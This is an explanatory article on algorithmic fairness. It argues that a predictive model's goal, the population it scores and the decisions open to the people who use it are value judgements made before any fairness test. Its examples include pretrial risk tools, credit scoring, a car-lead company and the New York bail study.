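# Value judgements in a predictive model's goal, population and available decisions

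## What has been decided before a model is tested for fairness?

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices often act on a forecast about a person. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a judge wants to know whether an arrested person will return to court. A predictive model makes the forecast by finding patterns in the records of earlier cases and applying them to the new one. Some models are point systems that a clerk could add up by hand, and others are large machine-learning systems. Institutions also use them in hiring, child protection, immigration detention and public health.

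Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether predictive models, without good reason, work less well for some groups than for others or burden them more. These groups are most often defined by race, sex or class. Researchers were already debating what makes an educational test fair in the 1960s. Newer work has produced many fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that an auditor can check against a file of cases. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) catalogued these criteria in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They began by warning that before anyone can run the check, somebody has decided what the model is for, which people it will cover and what may happen to them as a result. Most of the technical literature starts from those decisions.

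### From a record to a decision

Pretrial release is one of two recurring examples in this literature. In the United States, an arrested person comes before a judge, usually within a day or two, and the judge decides what happens until the trial. The law still presumes the defendant innocent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the judge's options as release without conditions, release with conditions (such as supervision), money bail, and detention in jail. It cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places where a risk assessment tool informed the decision.

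The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one such tool. According to *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool, the PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to predict three outcomes: a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The score for missed hearings runs from 1 to 6 and uses only four of the nine facts. A person gets one point for having another charge pending, one for a prior conviction and two for a single missed hearing in the past two years. Someone with all three has four points, which converts to a score of 4.

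*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) compared the scores with outcomes in about 7,000 closed cases in Multnomah County, Oregon. The share of people who missed a hearing and had a warrant issued for it was 14.5% in group 1, 35.3% in group 4 and 43.2% in group 6. The score therefore sorts people by risk, but only roughly. When one person who missed court and one who did not were picked at random, the tool ranked the person who missed court as the higher risk about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

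A score is separate from the decision a judge makes with it. Judges in Multnomah County use the score to set how closely to monitor the people they release, not to choose between jail and release. The strictest level is a weekly phone call and perhaps one in-person visit a month. APPR's *Promoting Success* advises that the chart matching scores to release conditions "should never include detention". But research papers usually reduce the judge's options to release or detain, and under such a rule the same high score could put a person in jail. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) concludes more generally that a prediction does not by itself create unfairness, which depends on the rule for acting on it.

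Lending is the other standard example. *What is a credit score?*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), defines a credit score as a prediction of a person's credit behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. Lenders use it to approve or refuse applications and to set interest rates and credit limits. Cut-offs are common. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, required a minimum credit score before its software would assess a borrower. *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* announced that a threshold on Fannie Mae's own risk estimate would replace that minimum. Fairness papers again tend to keep only two of the lender's options, approving and refusing.

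Mitchell and colleagues describe both examples with the same five letters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Pretrial release | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | What the decision-maker knows about the person | Age, criminal history | Employment, credit history |
| A | Group membership, sometimes part of V | Race, sex | Race, sex |
| Y | The outcome, still unknown at the time of decision | 1 = rearrest or missed court, 0 = neither | 1 = repays, 0 = defaults |
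| S | The score, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1 | Risk of rearrest or missed court | Chance of repayment |
| D | The decision | 1 = detain, 0 = release | 1 = grant, 0 = deny |

The model is a function ψ that turns V into a score, S = ψ(V), which estimates P(Y = 1 | V), the probability of the outcome given what the decision-maker knows. The simplest decision rule compares the score with a threshold c: D = 1 if S is at least c, and D = 0 otherwise. Mitchell and colleagues chose the coding so that D = Y always counts as the "correct" decision, which makes the error labels easy to misread. A false positive (D = 1, Y = 0) in the pretrial case is a person in jail who would have caused no trouble if released, while in lending it is a loan that goes bad. An applicant who would have repaid but gets no loan is a false negative.

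### What a fairness test measures

Suppose 1,000 arrested people all belong to one group, and an observer knows which 300 would miss court if released and which 700 would attend. No real court knows this, because people in jail have no chance to miss a hearing. The court in this example detains everyone whose score reaches the threshold, a total of 300 people.

| | Would miss court (Y = 1) | Would attend (Y = 0) | Total |
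|---|---|---|---|
| Detained (D = 1) | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Released (D = 0) | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A table of this form is a confusion matrix, and most of the fairness criteria are ratios calculated from it. The false positive rate is the share of the 700 would-be attenders whom the court jails, or about 17% (120 / 700). The positive predictive value is the share of the 300 detained people who would have missed court, or 60% (180 / 300). The 120 people detained needlessly affect both figures, but they make up about 17% of the would-be attenders and 40% of those detained. Mitchell and colleagues connect the choice of denominator with a point of view. A defendant who would have returned to court cares how often such people are jailed, while a judge, who has to decide from the score without knowing the outcome, cares how often a high score is right.

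A fairness criterion requires some such figure to be the same in every group. Equal error rates means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (the false negative rate here is 120 / 300, the share of would-be absentees whom the court releases). Calibration applies to the score and requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 30% in each group go on to have the outcome. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a. Equal positive predictive value is its rough counterpart for yes-or-no decisions. Equal decision rates, or demographic parity, means that the court detains the same share of each group, regardless of Y. Though it can look crude, this criterion is useful where nobody can observe Y, or where the records of Y are skewed because police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

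When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, and prediction is imperfect, these criteria generally cannot all hold together. Take another group of 1,000 people, of whom 500 would miss court. Let the model serve the judge just as well as before, so that 60% of the people it sends to jail would have missed court, and let it again catch 60% of the would-be absentees. The court now detains 500 people, of whom 300 would have missed court and 200 would have attended. The false positive rate is 200 / 500, or 40%, where the earlier group had 17%. The detention rate is 50%, where the earlier group had 30%. Nobody tampered with the model to get this result. If p is the share of a group who would miss court, the definitions alone give

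false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

where PPV is the positive predictive value and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of would-be absentees whom the court detains. Hold PPV and TPR equal across groups, and a higher p forces a higher false positive rate.

This arithmetic explains the field's best-known dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US criminal justice. It reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that defendants labelled high-risk were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were accurate. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, no adjustment could have satisfied both sides as long as rearrest rates differed by race and the tool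 made mistakes.

### What lies outside the table

Every number in the invented example depends on three stipulations. The 1,000 people are the affected population. The column headings, missing court or attending, are the target variable, which stands in for whatever larger goal the court has. The row headings, detained or released, are the decision space. An auditor who recomputes the cells will not learn whether attendance is the only thing the court should care about, whether police should have arrested these people, or whether jail was a sensible alternative to release.

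Mitchell and colleagues single out the social objective, the people subject to the decision and the available actions as choices that are "fundamental to whether the model will ultimately advance fairness in society".

The social objective is the purpose the model serves. For a court, it may be to jail fewer people before trial while protecting the public, and for a bank it may simply be profit. Stakeholders often disagree about the objective, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Someone who rejects the goal has no reason to welcome a model that advances it, however many fairness criteria the model satisfies. Even people who agree on a goal must pick something measurable to predict, and they risk omitted payoff bias, the error of judging by one outcome when the goal includes others.

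People enter the population a model scores through some process, such as an arrest or a loan application. The model can satisfy a fairness criterion among those people even if that process is unfair. Testing a model against a fairness criterion can also show whether a court distributes detention evenly across groups, but not whether detention is acceptable or whether the available decisions leave out a better option.

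Together, these assumptions narrow the question from whether a policy is good to whether a model that predicts a single outcome has the right statistical properties. This limits what the fairness test can show no matter who made the assumptions, and the model's builders are often not to blame. A statute or a client may fix the goal and the options in advance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a contractor who builds a pretrial tool has no say over whom the police arrest.

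The argument first appeared as a preprint in November 2018. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), the revision of April 2020, sets out the three choices in nearly the words of the later article, but with a longer list of things a judge might offer instead of jail or bail: rides to court, child care, text-message reminders, drug counselling and help finding work. It also raises the possibility of replacing policies aimed at individuals with policies for whole communities. The *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application* published the article under a new title, online in November 2020 and in its 2021 volume. That version shortens the list but discusses rides, child care and reminders in its closing pages, alongside proposals on the other choices, such as stating the goal of a pretrial tool openly and shrinking the population it covers, for example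 by decriminalising marijuana so that police make fewer arrests.

Once the goal, population and decisions are set, developers still face choices that Mitchell and colleagues treat separately as the "statistical learning problem". They choose training data, which may be skewed. A pretrial model typically learns only from people whom courts released, and a lending model may learn only from people who got their loans. Developers also choose features, such as whether a missed hearing from long ago still counts. In the PSA, it adds one point, while recent ones can add four. Finally, they choose the model's mathematical form and the metric for its performance. The usual metrics give everyone's errors equal weight, so wrongly refusing someone a loan for education counts the same as wrongly refusing a similar loan for a vacation home.

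Fairness criteria can also miss problems in these later choices, but the choices mostly concern how well the model does its task, which better data or another method can often improve. A bank cannot use data alone to settle whether profit should be its goal. Choosing a target variable can involve both technical and value judgements. Some researchers have proposed that pretrial tools predict only rearrest for violent crime, arguing that arrest records measure violent crime with less error. This would also change what the court is trying to prevent.

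The same questions apply when a language model does the scoring, since Liu and colleagues' framework, which follows predictions through to decisions and outcomes, covers generative AI as well as older methods. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT approved invented mortgage applications at about the same rate whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically white name. The test still limited the decisions to approve and deny, and the population to people who had applied.

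Language models now also help to build predictive models, and the choices involved can go unnoticed. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predictive models in child welfare, health care and employment. Past decisions have already shaped the outcomes recorded in these fields. For example, a child whom caseworkers helped can look, in the records, like a child who was never in danger. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models in the August 2026 round allowed for this in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. Five newer models allowed for it in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study of expert analysts working with an AI agent, in which 92% of the analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent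 to favour.

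## Why are these value judgements and not technical settings?

A developer choosing between two mathematical forms for a pretrial model can try both on old cases and keep the one that predicts better. This test can't show whether the model should predict missed hearings or violent crime. One may be easier to predict, but that gives a court no reason to care more about it. Evidence can settle a technical choice once people agree on what they want, but choosing the goal, population and decisions largely means deciding what they want.

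### What evidence leaves open

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss how US colleges predict the discount that would persuade each applicant to enrol. Suppose tuition is $20,000 a year. A college can give one poor student a full scholarship, or it can split the same money into four discounts of $5,000 for richer students who would otherwise enrol elsewhere. The four richer students together pay $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. The college can learn from its enrolment records how well this plan works, but not whether raising revenue is a good use of financial aid. A college that wanted a more diverse student body could use the same records to spend the money differently.

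A prediction about the results of an action gives people a reason to take that action only if they also have a view about which results are worth having, whose results matter, and what one may do to get them. Each of these views involves a value judgement, and the three correspond roughly to the social objective, the affected population and the decision space.

Some researchers have kept the evidence fixed and changed only the goals. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) used estimates of how PROGRESA, a Mexican cash-transfer programme, affected different kinds of household to work out whom it would have helped under other preferences, with the same number of places. Depending on the preferences, children would have missed between 0.140 and 0.171 days of school a month on average, compared with 0.168 under the actual policy. A designer who valued only health would have given indigenous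 households slightly more priority. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to simulate different ways of allocating public housing. Some did more for tenants' overall welfare, while others reached more of the poorest applicants. The best one depended on how much weight society puts on redistribution, which the waiting-list data don't show.

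People who share a goal can still disagree about whose treatment counts. A court and its critics may both want to avoid needless harm but disagree about whether to consider a defendant's children, who are also harmed when a parent is jailed. Mitchell and colleagues note that a human decision-maker may consider a defendant's dependents, but the court's file has no rows for the children. An auditor who compares error rates among defendants has already assumed that defendants are the people to compare. Nobody can determine what the court owes to anyone else by adding more defendants to the file.

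An action is not permissible just because it works. Detaining every defendant would end missed hearings, but nobody argues for doing it on that basis. Facts can still change a person's mind about what is permissible. A judge who learned that text-message reminders prevent most missed hearings might conclude that jailing people to prevent them is wrong. But the judge would also need a principle to reach that conclusion, such as that the state should use the least harmful means available.

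The same choices appear when an engineer writes the problem down as mathematics. In optimisation, the engineer defines a set of possible decisions and a goal, called the objective, and a computer finds the decision that serves the goal best. Machine learning relies on optimisation, since training a model usually means finding the parameters that minimise some measure of error. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines the components of an optimisation problem one at a time. To write the objective, someone must decide which goals to include and how to weigh them against each other. To define the decision variable, someone must assume that a particular agent controls it, which skips the question of whether that agent should. In the paper's example, officials arrive at a regulatory fine through bureaucracy and deliberation, but an optimisation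 may represent it only as a number of dollars. Constraints restrict which decisions count as feasible, and engineers often add fairness as a constraint.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* writes a decision rule with a fairness requirement in this form:

choose D to maximise E[U(D)], subject to FC

U is the utility, a number for how desirable each result is to the decision-maker, and FC is a fairness criterion, such as equal false positive rates. Someone has to choose U, which expresses the objective, and list the values that D can take, which make up the decision space. E is an average over cases, so someone also has to decide which people the cases come from. Once these choices are made, finding the best rule is a technical problem. The fairness criterion rules out some solutions, but it cannot correct a bad objective or add a missing option. Some value judgements are made without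 anyone weighing them. For example, according to Laufer and colleagues, engineers sometimes choose a measure of error simply because it is easy to compute with.

### How bad each mistake would be

Philosophers of science have an older argument that values matter even after a researcher has fixed the question. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justification.

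Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values belong in justification too. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a significance level. At the usual 5%, they accept a one-in-twenty risk of finding an effect when there is none. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that the customary levels had no rigid theoretical justification.

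This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. It applies directly to thresholds. In the loan example of *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, a bank earns α if the customer repays, loses β if the customer defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is the better choice when

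p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

If the bank earns $10 on a repaid loan, loses $60 on a default and could earn $2 by using the money elsewhere, it should lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above about 89% (62 / 70). If it would lose only $30 on a default, the threshold falls to 80% (32 / 40), although the model and everyone's scores are the same. Both thresholds reflect only the bank's own money. If the bank also counted the harm to a reliable applicant whom it turns away, the threshold would fall further, and the bank could not learn from repayment records how much weight that harm should have.

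One reply to Rudner is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on it. This reply seems to suit predictive models, because their output is a probability. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which raises the same problem. His answer seems a little hasty, since a small error in a reported probability rarely does as much damage as a wrong yes or no. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele's defence relies partly on a more general account of the form in which these scientists must communicate their results. The form matters for risk tools because a judge often receives something coarser than a probability. The PSA gives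 a score from 1 to 6, and its designers had to decide where one score ends and the next begins.

Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make earlier in a study, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) applied the argument to tools that forecast whether a person will offend again. Biddle argues that these tools are value-laden in much the way human decisions are, because designing them involves trade-offs, some with serious and unequal effects on people's lives. A designer who labels people high-risk at a 30% chance of reoffending, rather than 50%, accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer people who go on to offend. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who also uses recidivism tools as an example, argues that critical parts of a model's design are value-laden, not only the data going in and the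 decisions coming out.

Inductive risk covers only part of the choice of objective. It explains why someone must weigh a needless detention against a missed hearing, but only once the court has decided that it wants to predict missed hearings. It also doesn't determine which people to score or which decisions to consider, and someone must settle both before applying it. The harm of a false alarm depends on the decision space. It can mean a weekly phone call for a defendant in Multnomah County, but it means jail under a release-or-detain rule. Someone must also decide whose harms to include before adding up the harms of error.

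Rudner deliberately left the choice of problem out of his argument. Earlier writers had claimed that science involves values because scientists choose what to study, and their opponents had answered that this choice comes before science and is not part of its method. Rudner thought the earlier claim was too weak to rely on. The distinction may matter to a philosopher defining scientific method, but a person can be jailed because of what a court chose to predict, whether or not that choice counts as part of the method.

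### How one company changed its target variable

Passi and Barocas studied how people make these choices in ordinary work. (Barocas is also one of Mitchell's co-authors.) From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The core data science team had eight to eleven members. The researcher conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, executives and business staff, and wrote more than 400 pages of field notes.

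The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp (also a pseudonym). CarCorp collects the details of people who need a car loan but have poor or short credit histories, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but they had not agreed on what quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually defined a good lead for a dealer as a person whom that dealer would finance. The data scientists' task was therefore to match people with the dealers most likely to lend to them.

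They needed records of dealers' past decisions for this, but few dealers had any incentive to share them. The team turned to credit scores, because dealers rely on them heavily. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, since US law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Its suppliers also used different ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. The business analysts then pointed out that market research and industry lore suggested people with scores above 500 had a much better chance of getting a loan. The team could therefore stop reconciling most of the ranges and predict only whether a person's score was above 500.

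| | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Whether a particular dealer would finance the person | Whether the person's credit score is above 500 |
| Someone with a score of 480 | Could go to a dealer who has financed similar people | Counts as a bad lead for every dealer |
| Dealers' past preferences | The model learns and repeats them | The model does not use them |

Staff always described the goal as lead quality, but the change would have affected who got a chance at a loan. Passi and Barocas do not say that the original plan was fairer. That plan would have given more people a chance, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' earlier lending. The cut-off at 500 might have introduced dealers to customers they would otherwise have overlooked, but it would have denied a chance to everyone below it. Someone who wants to widen access to loans and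 someone who wants to counter dealers' biases could reasonably choose different plans.

The staff did not explicitly debate these ethical implications. They changed the target because they lacked one kind of data and could approximate another. Their model did little better than a coin flip on people in the 476–525 range. Free tax data did not help, and the team decided not to buy data from the credit bureau Experian because nobody could tell in advance whether it would be useful. One analyst blamed the population. He said that everyone who came to CarCorp had trouble getting a loan, and that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that the company's data did not capture. He thought a model could separate high scores from low ones across the whole credit scale, but CarCorp needed to separate low scores from slightly higher ones.

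The company halted the project, so Passi and Barocas could only infer how either plan would have affected borrowers. They also chose this project because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, although they report similar dynamics in others. Their account is good evidence that a competent team can mistake a value judgement for a data problem, but weaker evidence of how often that happens.

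### If the law or the client sets the goal

The choice of goal is a value judgement even when a legislature or a bank makes it and the developer only carries it out. Developers might say that the choice is therefore not their responsibility. That is a fair defence where a statute names the exact outcome to predict, though it covers only the choice of outcome. Whether a legislature, an agency or the people affected should have the authority to make that choice is a separate question.

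Instructions seldom specify a model's goal exactly. CarCorp's managers asked for better leads, and gaps in the data did much to determine what "better" meant. Public mandates also leave room for interpretation. In 2013 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development required homelessness services to standardise their assessments and prioritise the most vulnerable people. Liu and colleagues describe the VI-SPDAT, a tool developed that year, which many places have used to rank people for scarce housing. Its developers could not work out from the word "vulnerable" alone how to weigh a serious illness against years of sleeping outside. Even a modeller who accepts a client's goal as given has judged that it is acceptable enough to work for.

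### If only decisions can be unfair

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* proposes a division of labour that would leave the modeller with fewer value judgements. If unfairness depends on how people act on a prediction, then COMPAS creates no discrimination until judges use its scores. Unlike a prediction, a decision has no "ground truth" to match, so people have to judge it by its purpose and consequences. The paper therefore makes the decision-maker, such as a bank manager, responsible for choosing a fairness criterion. The data scientist is responsible for providing a sound prediction and the information the manager needs to apply that criterion. The paper adds that data scientists often lack the context and competence to settle the normative questions.

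Much of this supports Mitchell and colleagues. If the same score is harmless with one set of options and harmful with another, nobody can assess a model's fairness without knowing the decision space. The division works less well for the target variable. The paper describes the modeller's task as predicting an unknown quantity that is relevant to the decision, and somebody has to judge what is relevant. A judge who receives the probability of a missed hearing can set a threshold, but cannot work out from that number whether the defendant would lose a job while in jail, or would come to court if someone offered a ride. Omitted payoff bias can therefore begin with the choice of target, before the decision-maker sees any scores.

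CarCorp's revised plan would have gone further, because it would never have sent dealers anyone who scored below 500. Even a dealer willing to lend to some of those people would not have had the chance. Filtering them out was itself a decision, and analysts and data scientists made it when they defined what the model should predict.

### If people and rules make the same choices

Removing the model would not remove these choices, as Mitchell and colleagues say in their conclusion. People also rely on predictions when they decide, and fairness criteria still conflict when a human makes the forecast. A judge without a risk tool still aims to prevent some harm, and still sees only the people whom the police have arrested.

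Social programmes often decide cases by written rules rather than by a predictive model or an official's discretion. Johnson and Zhang (2022) argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* that these rules are what algorithms would replace. In the usual method, which they call categorical prioritisation, officials choose which attributes should give an applicant priority, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and rank the categories. Johnson and Zhang studied this method in school funding formulas and in waiting lists for housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants in the United States pay their rent. Zhang and Johnson (2023) explain in *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* that local agencies have wide discretion over the vouchers.

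Liu and colleagues, summarising Johnson and Zhang's 2022 study, describe the voucher priorities as a loose mix of values: traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help, ties to the local community, and health needs. The priorities are not based on a specific housing outcome. Routine rules can also have unintended effects. *Voucher Waitlist Management Practices Disadvantage Poorest Applicants* (2020), from the US housing advocacy group NLIHC, reports research on two common practices: favouring local applicants, and removing people who do not answer letters sent to their last known address. Both can disadvantage the poorest households, who are more likely to have to move while they wait.

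A fair comparison therefore sets a model against the rules or officials it would replace. Johnson and Zhang think researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of categorical rules and the possibility that predictive algorithms could narrow inequalities. The choices are value judgements under either system, but institutions make them at different points. An official who writes "veterans first" has made a judgement that a rent-burdened tenant can read and dispute. With a predictive model, officials choose an outcome, such as becoming homeless within a year, and patterns in past cases then determine how veterans rank against other tenants. An advantage of the model is that someone must name the outcome, which the voucher rules do not require, but it may still go undiscussed. CarCorp's team had an explicit target, a credit score above 500, and never debated what it would mean for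 the people below it.

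## What is lost when a model predicts only part of the goal?

A court that chooses to have a model predict missed hearings usually has other goals too, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home with young children. Researchers who compare the model with a judge tend to count only the outcome the model predicts, so a judge who was also pursuing the other goals can look like a poor forecaster.

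Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, called this problem omitted payoff bias. A payoff, in economics, is whatever makes the result of a decision better or worse for the person deciding, and the bias arises when a comparison leaves some payoffs out. They studied whether an algorithm could improve on the bail decisions of New York judges. Showing that the algorithm was better at predicting missed hearings would not have been enough. If the judges had also been trying to treat racial groups more equally, for example, the algorithm might have reduced missed hearings only by treating those groups less equally.

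Mitchell and colleagues use the term more widely, for any case in which people fall short of a larger goal because they narrowed it to one measured outcome. One of their examples is a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, although higher education has other purposes. This is a problem whether or not anyone compares the model with a human admissions officer.

The two uses of "omitted payoff bias" lead to different conclusions when judges neglect the same thing as the model. If New York judges gave no thought to defendants' children, they sacrificed nothing for the children's sake, so a comparison that ignores children is fair to the judges. But the court would still be jailing parents without counting the harm to their families, which is omitted payoff bias in the wider sense.

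### Two defendants and one place in jail

Suppose a judge has one jail place and two defendants, A and B. A missed hearing does 10 units of harm, and jail is certain to prevent it. Jail also does some harm of its own, c, to the defendant and to anyone who depends on the defendant. If p is the risk of missing court, then

net benefit of detention = 10p − c

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | Sole carer of two children | None |
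| Risk of missing court, p | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Expected harm prevented, 10p | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Harm of detention, c | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit | −2.0 | +0.5 |

A rule based on risk alone detains A, which does more harm than good, when detaining B would have been worthwhile. But an analyst who counts only missed hearings would prefer this rule to a judge who detains B, because the rule prevents 0.30 missed hearings on average instead of 0.25, or 20% more.

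Detention is worthwhile when p exceeds c / 10, which is 50% for A and 20% for B. A single threshold would be right only if jail harmed everyone equally.

Calibration cannot reveal the mistake, because both scores can be right. Among 1,000 people like A, 300 would miss court, and among 1,000 people like B, 250 would. The model would pass even if an auditor tested calibration separately for sole carers and everyone else, because the test compares scores with outcomes and does not include c. More accurate predictions would not solve the problem either. If A and B would both miss court, a perfect model would give them the same score, although detaining A would be worth 5 units and detaining B would be worth 8.

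Error rates have the same limitation. Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would attend court if released, and a court jails 10 of them from each group. The false positive rate is 10% in both. If c is 5 for each person wrongly jailed in one group and 2 for each in the other, the court has done 50 units of needless harm to the first group and 20 to the second.

None of this proves that carers should go free. If c should be 2 for both defendants, it is right to detain A. But a court that ranks people by risk is also making a judgement about c, that it doesn't differ enough between people to change the ranking.

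### Why a fuller file may not help

The name "omitted payoff bias" resembles "omitted variable bias", a standard problem in research on cause and effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether jail makes people lose their jobs, and compares the later employment of people who were in jail before trial with that of people who were at home. If the jailed group already had less steady work and the researcher has no record of it, the researcher will attribute that earlier difference to jail. The missing variable distorts the estimate because it is related to both jail and later employment.

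A forecast does not have to separate causes in this way. If the court's file leaves out work history, a score of 30% can still be right on average for people with the same file. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the danger for prediction comes instead from omitted variables that correlate with payoffs.

The two biases also need different remedies. Researchers can often deal with omitted variable bias by measuring the missing variable and including it in the analysis. A developer could add "sole carer" to the inputs of a pretrial model, but the output would still be the risk of missing court. If carers miss more hearings because they can't find anyone to look after their children, A's score might rise from 0.30 to 0.35, making A a stronger candidate for jail. The court would have to include the children in its payoff, for instance by requiring a higher risk before it detains a sole carer.

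Lack of child care could therefore make a person more likely to miss court and also increase the harm of detaining them. When p and c rise together like this, a rule that detains the riskiest people will also tend to detain those whom jail harms most.

### Adding up the results for everyone

Analysts usually evaluate a whole policy by giving each result a utility and adding up the utilities. The court in the earlier example detained 300 of 1,000 people, and 180 of those detained would have missed a hearing. If c is 4 for everyone, the total benefit is 10 × 180 − 4 × 300, or 600 units. If 100 of the 300 are sole carers for whom c is 10, the harm of detention rises from 1,200 units to 1,800 and the total benefit falls to zero, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

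Mitchell and colleagues list three assumptions behind the usual ways of evaluating predictive models: that analysts can evaluate people separately, symmetrically and simultaneously.

Symmetry means giving the same weight to the same kind of error, whoever suffers it. The total of 600 depended on this assumption.

Separate evaluation assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on the decision about someone else. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a family in which refusing one member a loan affects whether another can repay theirs. In court, the assumption would fail if A and B were the parents of the same children. Jailing either would leave one parent at home, but jailing both would leave nobody. The harm would then be greater than the sum of the two separate harms, which a court could not discover by considering one defendant at a time.

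Adding up separate utilities also resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that measures a society's welfare by the sum of its members' welfare. Someone who cares how harm is distributed could reject the total even if every number in it were right. For example, a total of 600 may not show that most of the harm of detention fell on one neighbourhood.

Simultaneous evaluation treats all the decisions as one batch and ignores how people respond over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bernard Harcourt's 2008 work on predictive policing, in which targeting people by prediction can backfire if they respond to changes in their chance of being policed. For example, police might move patrols from a group with little crime to one with more. If the heavily policed group hardly changes its behaviour and the other group commits many more offences with fewer officers watching, total crime will rise,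 even if the original forecasts were accurate when the police made them.

When all three assumptions hold and the score is accurate, the rule with the highest total utility applies one threshold to everyone. This is a reasonable argument for ranking defendants by risk, but it depends on the assumptions. A and B needed thresholds of 50% and 20% because they violate the symmetry assumption.

### How the New York bail study compared judges with an algorithm

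Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and had a judge decide whether to release them. They set aside 203,338 of the cases for a final check and worked with the remaining 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants. Of the people released, 15.2% missed a hearing and 25.8% were arrested again before their case ended.

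New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the algorithm predicted that risk. The working paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which can mislead readers because its headline reduction in crime is a reduction in missed hearings. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, many small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs covered the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race.

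The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the algorithm's riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges might have misjudged the risk, or they might have known it and thought jail was justified only in extreme cases.

Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so Kleinberg and colleagues could compare judges to separate the two explanations. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants, and its missed-hearing rate was 9.9% lower. It could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 2.8%, if it had chosen the riskiest of the people the most lenient group released. A judge with a high bar for detention should still jail the riskiest people first, but the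 stricter judges jailed many low-risk people while releasing others at higher risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails people from the top of the list. They had no outcomes for people whom judges had jailed (the problem of selective labels), so they gave each of them the missed-hearing rate of similar people whom judges had released. Per 1,000 defendants, the results were:

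| | People jailed | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people as the judges | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, allowing as many missed hearings as the judges | 153 | 113 |

The working paper's abstract reports up to 24.8% fewer missed hearings or a jail population up to 42.0% smaller. The 2018 article by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, published under the same title in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, gives 24.7% and 41.9%. In a separate dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the algorithm predicted either a missed hearing or a new arrest, the corresponding reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%.

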